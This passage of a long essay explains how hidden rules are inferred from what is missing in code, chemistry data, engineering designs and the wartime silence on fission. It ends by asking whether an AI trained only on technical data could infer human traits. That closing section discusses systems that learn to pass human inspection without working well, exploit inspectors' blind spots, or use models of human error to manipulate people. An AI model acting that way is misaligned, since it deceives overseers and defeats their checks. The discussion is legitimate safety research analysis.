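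In another test, two programmers used Daikon while extending an undocumented program of 563 lines. They expected it to report that one variable was always smaller than another, but it reported only that the variable was never larger. The programmers looked up the runs in which the two were equal and found that the program sometimes went past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed the error, even though the program came with 5,542 test cases.

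Running more tests can show that a rule is false, but it can't prove that the rule always holds. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, therefore passed the rules Daikon had inferred from test runs to a second tool, which examines the code to check whether a rule holds in every possible run. A proof shows that the program enforces the rule, so the absence of violations in the test records can't be an accident of which tests were run.

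### What programmers consistently do

A large program also contains conventions that no single function enforces. In Linux, for example, code takes a lock before changing shared data, so that two parts of the system don't change the data at once, and it must release the lock afterwards. Hundreds or thousands of developers had built up such rules with almost no documentation, so Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, inferred the rules from the code in order to find violations. If code releases a lock after taking it in 999 places out of 1,000, the release is probably obligatory and the exception is probably a mistake.

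To decide which exceptions to look at first, they gave each possible rule a score:

$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply, *e* is the number that follow it, and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance, which they usually set at 0.9. A rule that holds in 999 places out of 1,000 scores 10.4. One that holds in 950 out of 1,000 scores 5.3, but one that holds in 19 out of 20, the same share, scores only 0.7. A gap therefore scores higher when it persists through more opportunities.

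One of their checkers looked for functions that free memory. A program must not use memory after freeing it. The checker first treated every function as if it freed whatever it was passed, then counted how often the surrounding code used the same thing afterwards. If code almost never does, the function probably frees memory, and the rare later uses are probably bugs. Among the results for the 14 highest-ranked functions, the researchers found 23 real errors and 11 false alarms.

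The researchers got the same figures when they looked for calls that should come in pairs, such as taking and releasing a lock. They did better with a checker that flagged code for not testing whether a function had succeeded, which found 195 real errors and raised 37 false alarms in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. False alarms made up about a third of the inspected reports in the first two cases and a sixth in the last. These rates apply to the most promising reports, because the researchers started at the top of each list and stopped when false alarms became too frequent. They judged the reports by reading the code and sent almost all the bugs to the systems' developers, who fixed many of them.

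The method assumes that programmers are usually right, much as constraint inference assumes a competent agent. It also uses function names, which programmers choose to help other people understand the code. Testing every function would have taken too long, so the search for freed memory considered only functions with names containing words like "free" or "dealloc".

Copying can make a convention look better supported than it is. Engler and colleagues found one mistake that programmers had pasted into twenty places. Those copies are weaker evidence of what programmers believe than twenty separate decisions would be.

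People may also follow a practice consistently after the reason for it has gone. In one commercial system, four pieces of code checked whether the function GetFrame had failed, although the function never returned and so could not report a failure. An early version could fail, and programmers kept copying the check after the function changed. A learner that counted checks would have wrongly concluded that the check was required.

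### From counting code to interpreting it

Counting also works badly where mistakes are common. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Linux power-management function that had led to more than ninety bugs, although the system calls it only a few hundred times. The function adds one to a counter even when it fails, whereas similar functions do so only when they succeed, and programmers often forget to reverse the addition. If 90 of 300 calls were wrong, the correct practice would score about −11.5, and the real errors would rank at the bottom of the list.

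When a developer fixes a bug, BugStone, a system by Wu and colleagues, uses a language model to turn the fix into a general rule. Conventional software then finds other places where the rule might apply, and the model assesses whether each one breaks it. The bug fix is direct negative evidence, which the system uses to interpret absences elsewhere, such as a missing check.

With 135 of these rules, BugStone flagged 22,568 places in Linux. The researchers examined 400 by hand and confirmed 246, or about 62%. On a collection of known bugs, 92% of its reports had been correct, so its performance there was a poor guide to how well it would find new ones. One rule applied to a function used 197 times. BugStone flagged ten of those uses, and four were real violations.

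Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, show a language model one function at a time and ask what the programmer was assuming. In one example, a function cancels a payment after checking that it belongs to the right website and is still pending, but doesn't check that it belongs to the person who wants to cancel it. Their system, Creed, has no other code to compare the function with, so it identifies the missing check from what the language model has already learned about security.

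The researchers tested Creed on 50 functions with recently disclosed vulnerabilities, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model. Creed correctly explained 39 of the vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that 21 of the 50 had no general pattern in the code that would have helped a conventional checker, and Creed explained 15 of these. The first problem Creed reported was real in 37 functions, though in 14 of them it was not the vulnerability the researchers were looking for. But every function in the test contained a known vulnerability, so false alarms would presumably be more common in ordinary code.

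One fault that Creed missed allowed people to share files they had no permission to download. To notice that something was missing, a reader would have to know that this application is meant to prevent such sharing, not just understand security in general.

### Molecules that chemists leave out

A chemical might rarely appear in published reactions because it rarely works. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, using crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with amines, a large family of nitrogen compounds. A public database held 5,010 such crystal structures involving 415 amines. Seventy of these amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures, an average of about 56 structures for each popular amine and three for each of the others.

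The researchers selected 55 amines: 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 that were absent from the database. Suppliers sold all of them, and the popular ones were not significantly cheaper. They ran about ten reactions with each amine, 548 in all. For each reaction, they chose the acidity and the quantity of amine at random within physically sensible limits, most often near the values in the literature.

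Seventeen of the popular amines (63%) produced a good crystal at least once, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%). The sample is too small to rule out an advantage of about ten percentage points for the popular amines, but that could not explain an eighteenfold difference in how often the two groups appear in the database. Jia and colleagues conclude that chemists caused the imbalance, but do not claim to know exactly why. Chemists may repeat what worked for them or their supervisors, or prefer symmetrical molecules because these are attractive or easy to remember.

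Laboratory notebooks revealed another habit. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, almost all at pH 8, the value in an earlier publication. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH, and more often at higher values. A learner given only the notebooks could not have told whether other pH values were rare because they were unsuitable or because the students seldom chose to try them.

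This habit affected machine-learning models. Jia and colleagues trained one model on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones. Both sets included failures. The first model correctly predicted the outcomes of 69% of 110 new reactions with unfamiliar amines, and the second 79%. They disagreed about 23 reactions. The first model predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the researchers had also chosen the test conditions at random. Still, the first model too often predicted failure under conditions that chemists had seldom explored.

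### Failures that chemists do not publish

A reaction can also be missing from the literature because chemists tried it and it failed. Journal readers can't tell such a reaction from one that nobody has attempted, but laboratory notebooks can contain records of the failures. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues used failed reactions from their laboratory's archives to train a model that predicts whether a reaction will produce crystals.

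*Rolling the dice again*, a later account of this line of work, explains that a model trained almost entirely on successful reactions cannot predict which conditions will fail. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* adds that leaving out failures makes models overconfident. Missing failures can therefore lead a model to overestimate how many reactions will work. If the data include failures but cover only a narrow range of conditions, the model may instead underestimate how many will work elsewhere.

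Even a large record may not solve the problem. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Wiktor Beker and colleagues (2022) used more than 10,000 published examples of a common method for joining two molecules. They trained several kinds of model to predict the best solvent and base for a given pair, but none did significantly better than simply recommending whatever chemists used most often. Beker and colleagues suggest that chemists' preferences, the availability of ingredients and the lack of reported failures may all have contributed.

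### Recognizing a chemist from a molecule

Some habits are distinctive enough to identify a person. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, recall a meeting where an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and recognized the style of another chemist, Stuart Schreiber. To test whether a model could do the same, they trained one on molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of tests of drug-like compounds, and on the names of 1,815 prolific authors. Given only a molecule's structure, the model correctly named an author of the relevant paper 27% of the time with its first guess and 60% of the time within its top five. A model that used only how common each author was made a correct first guess 0.03% of the time.

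Blevins and Quigley then tried to predict whether a molecule would be active against a particular protein. They used two models, both of which received the protein's identity. The first also received the molecule's structure, while the second instead received the probability that each of the 1,815 authors had made the molecule. The first model ranked an active molecule above an inactive one 65.6% of the time and the second did so 65.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

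Researchers have concluded that a model could predict a molecule's activity well by identifying the chemist behind it and associating that chemist with the proteins they usually work on. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner. A model that relied on the chemist's identity might likewise give right answers without having learned why a molecule works.

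This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The author probabilities are calculated from the molecule's structure, and Blevins and Quigley found that they could recover much of the structural description from those probabilities. The second model may therefore have learned some real chemistry too. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on chemists absent from the training data, which would help show how much the models' performance depends on recognizing the chemist.

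### Designs that break physical limits

Engineers also keep mainly designs that work. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2024), Lyle Regenwetter and colleagues studied models that generate designs for ship hulls, vehicles and other products. A model trained only on valid designs has to infer the limits on a design from the absence of invalid ones, and it often generates designs that break those limits.

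Good designs can lie very close to a limit, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose that two parts of a machine must be at least 2 mm apart, and that engineers save space by making the gap 2.05 mm. If a model reproduces this distance with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, about three in ten of its designs will have too small a gap. Yet the cluster of values just above 2 mm is a strong clue that a limit exists. Daikon uses this kind of clue to determine whether to report a maximum or minimum. A generative model that only imitates the designs may instead produce values on both sides of the limit.

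Regenwetter and colleagues improved the results by training models on invalid designs as well. On some problems, their method produced one sixth as many invalid designs as ordinary models did, with one eighth as much data. But someone must first recognize that a design is invalid. A simulation might show that a hull performs badly, for example, or engineers might already know a safety requirement. The method is therefore more useful for keeping a model's designs within known limits than for discovering unknown ones.

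### The missing papers on fission

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response in the American journals, and no other papers on fission. The leading nuclear physicists weren't publishing on other topics either. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort.

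The lack of a response meant little by itself, since many papers get none. The lack of any published work on fission was much more surprising, because the discovery of fission had set off a rush of papers in 1939. Suppose the issues Flyorov read would have contained twenty fission papers in peacetime, and the war had reduced this by three quarters. He should still have expected five, and the probability of finding none would be less than 0.01.

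This calculation makes an accidental gap unlikely, but it doesn't show that the Americans were working on a bomb. Many of their nuclear physicists had gone to work on radar, which would also have kept their names out of the journals. Flyorov's conclusion depended on things he already knew. He knew that fission might make a powerful explosive, who the leading researchers were, and that physicists normally hurry to publish exciting results. He could also imagine why a government at war might stop them.

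Flyorov's conclusion was correct. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940, and Soviet agents had already obtained reports of British work on a uranium bomb in 1941. It is less clear how much his letter influenced the Soviet Union's decision to start its own programme.

In the earlier cabin example, if bear tracks had been everywhere the week before, a visitor might notice that somebody was now covering them. The American physicists' silence was suspicious in the same way. They might have concealed more by continuing to publish a few unimportant papers on fission.

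### Physics, habit or intention

| What was missing | Main cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lists outside Daikon's range of lengths | The researchers' choice of tests | A second set of tests |
| Uses of memory after a program frees it | Programmers' intention to avoid errors | Inspection of the code |
| Crystals made with unpopular amines | Chemists' habits | Random experiments |
| Published reports of failed reactions | Chemistry and publishing habits | Laboratory notebooks |
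| Invalid engineering designs | Physical limits and safety rules | Simulations and known requirements |
| American papers on fission | Deliberate secrecy | Intelligence reports and later disclosures |

A more complete gap is not necessarily more likely to have a physical cause. The students kept almost entirely to pH 8 out of habit, even though other values worked. A gap can also have more than one cause. Programmers avoid freed memory on purpose, but they need to only because of how computers reuse it. A failed reaction produces no crystal because of chemistry, but its absence from the journals also depends on what chemists choose to publish.

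Experiments are good at testing whether physics explains a gap. If the missing option works as well as the usual one, people must have had some other reason for leaving it out, or no reason at all, but it is harder to find out which. Chemists might avoid the worst-smelling amines, for instance, but an experiment that measured only whether crystals formed would give the same result if chemists had never thought of using those amines.

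## Whether a strong learner could infer human limits and preferences from technical data alone

Flyorov could interpret the silence in the physics journals because he already knew how physicists and governments behave. Some AI safety researchers have proposed training a system only on science and engineering. Such a system would lack this knowledge unless it could infer it from the technical records.

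### Why leave people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more research on advanced AI without human models, meaning models of what people want or approve of, or of how people think and act. Their main example is a system that designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented cities and check whether the designs look sensible. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good but works badly, and the engineers may miss this because their check relies on human judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject. A system that knew only about transport couldn't aim for approval in this way, so a design that looked good would be better evidence that it worked well.

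They also worry about mistakes in building the system. A system that accidentally pursued the wrong goal could do more harm if it understood people, because it could predict what they would overlook, or manipulate them. If a programming error reversed the system's goal, it would be better if that goal were about abstract puzzles than about human preferences. A very detailed model of a person might even be capable of suffering.

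Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, has described a related proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a system could be very valuable, for example in working out how proteins fold. But it could not help with research on making other AI systems do what people want, since that requires reasoning about people. It might also build a second system that did reason about people.

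A strict ban on human models would also harm safety by ruling out some kinds of oversight, because people who inspect a system's reasoning and reject what they dislike give it information about themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant see a milder version of this problem in their own proposal. Engineers who keep fixing a system until its designs pass inspection are selecting for designs that pass, even if the system has no information about the inspectors.

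Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal something about the motives behind them. A transit network is for people to use, and a puzzle contains information about whoever wrote it. They think a system trained in a virtual world generated by a program would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video that people made. A technical corpus falls somewhere in between, because people made all of it, although little of it is about them. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate how much such a corpus would reveal.

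### From missing steps to a climber

To infer a fact about people from a missing design, a learner has to know that the design was possible and estimate how often it would appear if nothing ruled it out. The learner must then notice that it is missing and work out why.

Suppose a learner knows enough mechanics to see that a staircase could have steps anywhere from 50 to 500 mm high. In every drawing it has seen, they are between 150 and 200 mm. If all heights were equally likely, one design in nine would fall in this band, and three independent designs would all do so with a probability of

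$$\left(\frac{50}{450}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{729}$$

This assumes that the learner chose the band before it saw the drawings. If it chose the band afterwards, it should calculate how often three designs would fall within 50 mm of each other anywhere in the range. That would happen by chance about once in 29 times, so the evidence is much weaker. Ten independent designs would do so only once in 43 million times, so the learner could be nearly certain that something was limiting the height.

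The even spread of heights is also a doubtful assumption, because very low steps make a staircase long and floor space costs money. If cost alone put half of all designs in the band, three designs would all land there one time in eight, and ten designs one time in 1,024. To get the baseline right, the learner has to know what builders would do if nobody had to climb the stairs. In the vase example, Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their robot exactly how the room worked.

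The calculation also needs designs that are independent. Architects copy one another, and a thousand drawings that follow the same building code count as little more than one. A standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two drawings. A thousand drawings with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about ten, and further drawings of the same kind can never raise the number above ten. The formula is for averages, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a gap is worth. Still, one drawing from a country with a different code may tell the learner more than another million from the same one.

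A learner that is certain of a limit still does not know its cause. The length of people's legs, the law, the cost of building and habit could each produce the same drawings, so the learner would need other records to tell these causes apart.

| Possible cause of the limit | Records that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Legs | Similar limits under unrelated building codes, but not in stepped structures that nobody climbs |
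| Law | Limits that change abruptly at a border or on a certain date |
| Cost | Limits that move with the price of materials or floor space |
| Habit | Limits that differ between firms working under the same code and at the same prices |

Some of these records exist. Many dams have stepped spillways to slow falling water, and the steps can be far higher than 200 mm. The same concrete can therefore support higher steps, and builders use them where nobody has to climb. Ladder rungs are often about 300 mm apart, so 200 mm cannot be the most a leg can manage either.

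The two ends of the band may also have different causes. Legs could explain why no step is 400 mm high, but anybody who can climb 150 mm can climb 100 mm, so the lack of very low steps probably has more to do with floor space. The causes can also combine, since lawmakers may have chosen a limit with legs in mind. This all assumes the learner has some notion of a leg, which it could get from zoology if the corpus includes any.

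### One body behind many gaps

Any single gap has several plausible explanations, but a learner could compare gaps from different fields and look for one explanation that fits them all. Door handles are usually about a metre above the floor. Factories often muffle machines louder than about 85 decibels, although the noise does the machines no harm. Most screens redraw the picture at least 60 times a second, although a slower screen would use less power. Pharmaceutical companies sell tablets in a narrow range of doses, although a factory could press much larger ones. A single kind of body would account for all of these facts.

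Screens and recordings also reveal something about human senses. Nearly all colour screens mix red, green and blue light. A learner that knew some optics would see that three colours cannot reproduce the full spectrum of sunlight or a candle. Since engineers have almost never added more, it might guess that viewers can't see much difference. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples a second, enough to reproduce frequencies up to about 22,000 hertz. Microphones can pick up higher frequencies, which the designers apparently didn't need.

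To estimate roughly how strong such a combination is, suppose that unrelated causes would produce a limit compatible with a given body one time in five. The learner chooses the body after seeing the limits, so some of the agreement is guaranteed. If it needs two of five fields to settle the body's size and weight, only the other three test the idea, and they would all agree by chance once in 125 times. Counting all five would wrongly give once in 3,125. Each additional field would make a coincidence five times less likely. Copying is a weaker objection here than it was for the stairs, because the people who write building codes seldom choose sampling rates.

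Variation between buildings would help even more. Nursery schools have lower steps, handles, basins and chairs than offices, and a natural explanation for these differences occurring together is that the users are smaller. If every building served adults of similar size, the heights of steps and handles would hardly vary, and the records would contain no sign that the two are connected.

Fighter jets generally turn at no more than about nine times the force of gravity, while some missiles turn at thirty times or more. The jets also have a seat, a transparent canopy and an oxygen supply. A learner that sorted flying machines by these features would find the lower limit only in the group that has them. It could then suspect that the limit comes from whatever sits in the seat, since engineers design some missiles, which have no seat, to turn much harder.

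### Why the learner might get it wrong

The first difficulty is that a learner may be wrong about what was possible. In the chemistry experiments, neglected amines worked about as well as popular ones, which nobody could have known from the published structures alone. A learner can check many staircases by calculation because the mechanics is simple, but it can't check a drug or a new alloy as easily. If it has only the records, it may mistake something nobody tried for something that failed, and look for a human reason where there is none.

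Filtering creates another difficulty. To make a technical corpus, developers have to remove text about people from a larger collection, which creates new gaps close to the ones the learner would need as evidence. If the filter fully explains an absence, that absence is not evidence of anything else, as in the island experiments by Hayes and colleagues.

Suppose one staircase in twenty has steps lower than 150 mm, and nearly all of these are in nurseries and hospitals. A filter that removes text about children and patients might delete 99% of the documents that describe these low-stepped staircases. A thousand staircases would have included about fifty with low steps, but after filtering the expected number is one half, and the chance of finding none is about 0.61. A learner that did not know about the filter would put that chance at less than one in a billion billion, and conclude that something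 rules out low steps. It would also have lost the descriptions of nurseries, which were some of its best evidence that buildings have users of different sizes.

Filtering also leaves traces. A building code may cite a standard on wheelchair access that is no longer in the corpus, or skip from chapter 4 to chapter 6. A learner that noticed many such gaps might conclude that somebody had removed a subject, and could use the surrounding text to see where that subject mattered. The gaps would help it find where to look for evidence about people, but would reveal little about what people are like.

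Inferring preferences remains a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to engineers as well as to Alice and her vase. Even a complete record of what engineers would design in every situation would fit both a set of preferences and its exact opposite. A technical corpus contains far less than that, and it rarely includes the designs that engineers considered and rejected.

### Bodies, mistakes and values

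The case for leakage is strongest for physical limits, because different explanations of a physical limit often make different predictions about other machines, and a large corpus gives the learner many chances to check them. The learner would end up with a rough outline of a typical user. Suppose a drug works in several kinds of animal at about 7 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the usual tablet contains 500 mg. The learner might guess that the user weighs about 70 kg. Larger animals often need less of a drug per kilogram, so this guess could be too low, but the learner would still rule out a user the size of a mouse or an elephant.

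Technical work also contains evidence of the mistakes people make. These are more sensitive than a user's height and weight, which are not Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry and would hardly help a system deceive people. For example, many payment cards carry a number whose last digit a formula computes from the others. The usual formula catches every error in a single digit and almost every swap of two neighbouring digits. Electronic noise has no special tendency to swap neighbours, so a learner that understood the formula might infer that whatever copies these numbers does, even if the code never mentions a person.

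Software contains many similar precautions. Programs ask for confirmation before they delete a file, keep old versions for a while, and lock an account after several wrong passwords. A learner that never saw programs do otherwise could infer that users are hasty, forgetful and sometimes dishonest. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the ability to predict people's mistakes would make manipulation easier. A corpus with a lot of software may therefore be riskier than one with only physics and chemistry.

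A learner can learn what people approve of without knowing what a person is. For example, an archive of house plans that inspectors have passed contains no plans they would have refused. A system that imitates the archive learns to produce plans that pass, and it can do this without learning why they pass. This does no harm as long as the inspectors judge plans correctly. But if they regularly miss a fault, the archive will contain it, and the system may reproduce it in a form that gets past them.

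Values are much harder to recover, although the records contain some evidence of them. Engineers usually give a spacecraft more backup systems if it has a crew. A learner might notice that they spend more to avoid losing machines with seats than machines of similar cost without them, and could infer that they badly want to protect the occupants. But they might want this because the occupants are expensive to replace, because the law requires it, or because the machine can't operate without them. These reasons differ a great deal morally, but they could all lead to the same backup systems.

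Many human preferences do not affect technical designs. People care whether friends keep their promises and whether punishments are fair, but a learner could not infer this from drawings of bridges. At best, the records would show how engineers make trade-offs, such as between the floor space a staircase takes up and how comfortable it is to climb. These choices also reflect budgets and regulations, and they may reflect the preferences of whoever paid for the staircase rather than those of the people who use it.

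### Models that had to fill in missing facts

Language models can sometimes infer a fact that is never stated in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by number. One of these, "City 50337", was Paris. No training example came close to revealing this, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. When later asked which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to pick out the city's typical food from those of neighbouring countries, putting 57% of the probability on the right answer.

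The evidence in this experiment was much better than what a technical corpus would provide about people. Accurate distances from three suitable cities are enough to fix a point on a globe, and the models had about 5,000 somewhat noisy examples for each hidden place. Each place was labelled with the same number in every example. The models also already knew about Paris from their original training, so they only had to match a new label to a familiar city. A learner that had never read about people would have to form the idea of a person before it could match anything to it.

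Another of their tests is a little closer to this situation. The models saw outputs from a mixture of two functions, such as "subtract one" and "multiply by three", with no names and no hint that there were two. They then had to pick the right pair from a list. They did better than the baseline but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that compared them, and both are now very old, so these scores are little evidence about the limits of current systems.

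A second group of experiments removes a subject from the training data to see whether the model stays ignorant of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on general tests, but they scored at chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The remaining documents included a good deal of ordinary biology, but the models had not worked out the missing facts from them.

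The same models could answer such questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so they evidently still had the vocabulary and general knowledge to understand it. A system trained on technical data might likewise learn quickly about people from a few pages in a prompt, and its users' requests could show it what people want. Keeping it ignorant would also require controlling what it reads after training.

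In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from training data while keeping biology. They compared a filter that dropped whole documents with one that picked out individual words or parts of words. After word-level filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

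The effect grew with model size, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger learner will make up for missing text. But the effect is measured against an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The largest model was also very small by 2026 standards.

The source of that slow improvement is unclear. The models may have inferred some medicine from biology, or the filter may have missed some medical text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, though trained on English pages, picked up basic French because some of those pages contained a few French words. An experiment on leakage from gaps would have to exclude such leftovers, or researchers would mistake their effects for inference.

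The filtering method may matter too. In one version, Rathi and Radford left the medical words in the model's input but did not train it to predict them, so it could still learn something about them from their use as context. In the other, they replaced each medical word with a marker. This hides the word but shows the model where something is missing, and a model might learn which topics surround the markers. According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford also found that the first version suppressed medical knowledge less when it began later in training. Developers who wanted a model ignorant of people would probably have to filter the corpus from the start of training.

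These results are encouraging for the safety proposals, but they concern a different kind of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A filter could probably remove the names of the bones in a foot, which are precise facts. But the approximate size of a person affects nearly every object made for people, so information about it is not confined to a small set of documents. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute how durable the ignorance of filtered models is, and point out that the data left after removing a dataset may still support the same task.

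None of these experiments tested whether a model can infer human traits from designs that nobody built. The researchers either removed stated facts and then asked the model for them, or supplied positive clues such as distances. Learning from gaps may be harder, at least for small models. Wang and colleagues trained small models on conversations with children, and the models made little use of competing forms as evidence against a missing one.

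Controlled rearing could test this directly. Researchers could invent two kinds of user, one tall and one short, and generate a set of building drawings for each, leaving out all the door handles. They would then train a model from scratch on each set and ask both models where a handle should go. If the model that had seen only short users' stairs put the handle lower, it would have inferred more than a limit on stairs. Both models would need some other way to learn how leg length relates to arm reach, perhaps from descriptions of invented animals. The researchers could then duplicate more of the drawings, or filter out certain buildings, to see when the inference fails.

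Anyone testing whether a model can make these inferences would have to write the questions carefully. On the original multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The answer to a question about door handles could be just as easy to guess from the way the question was written, and the model would then seem to have inferred facts about the human body from technical data when it had only guessed which answer the examiner wanted.
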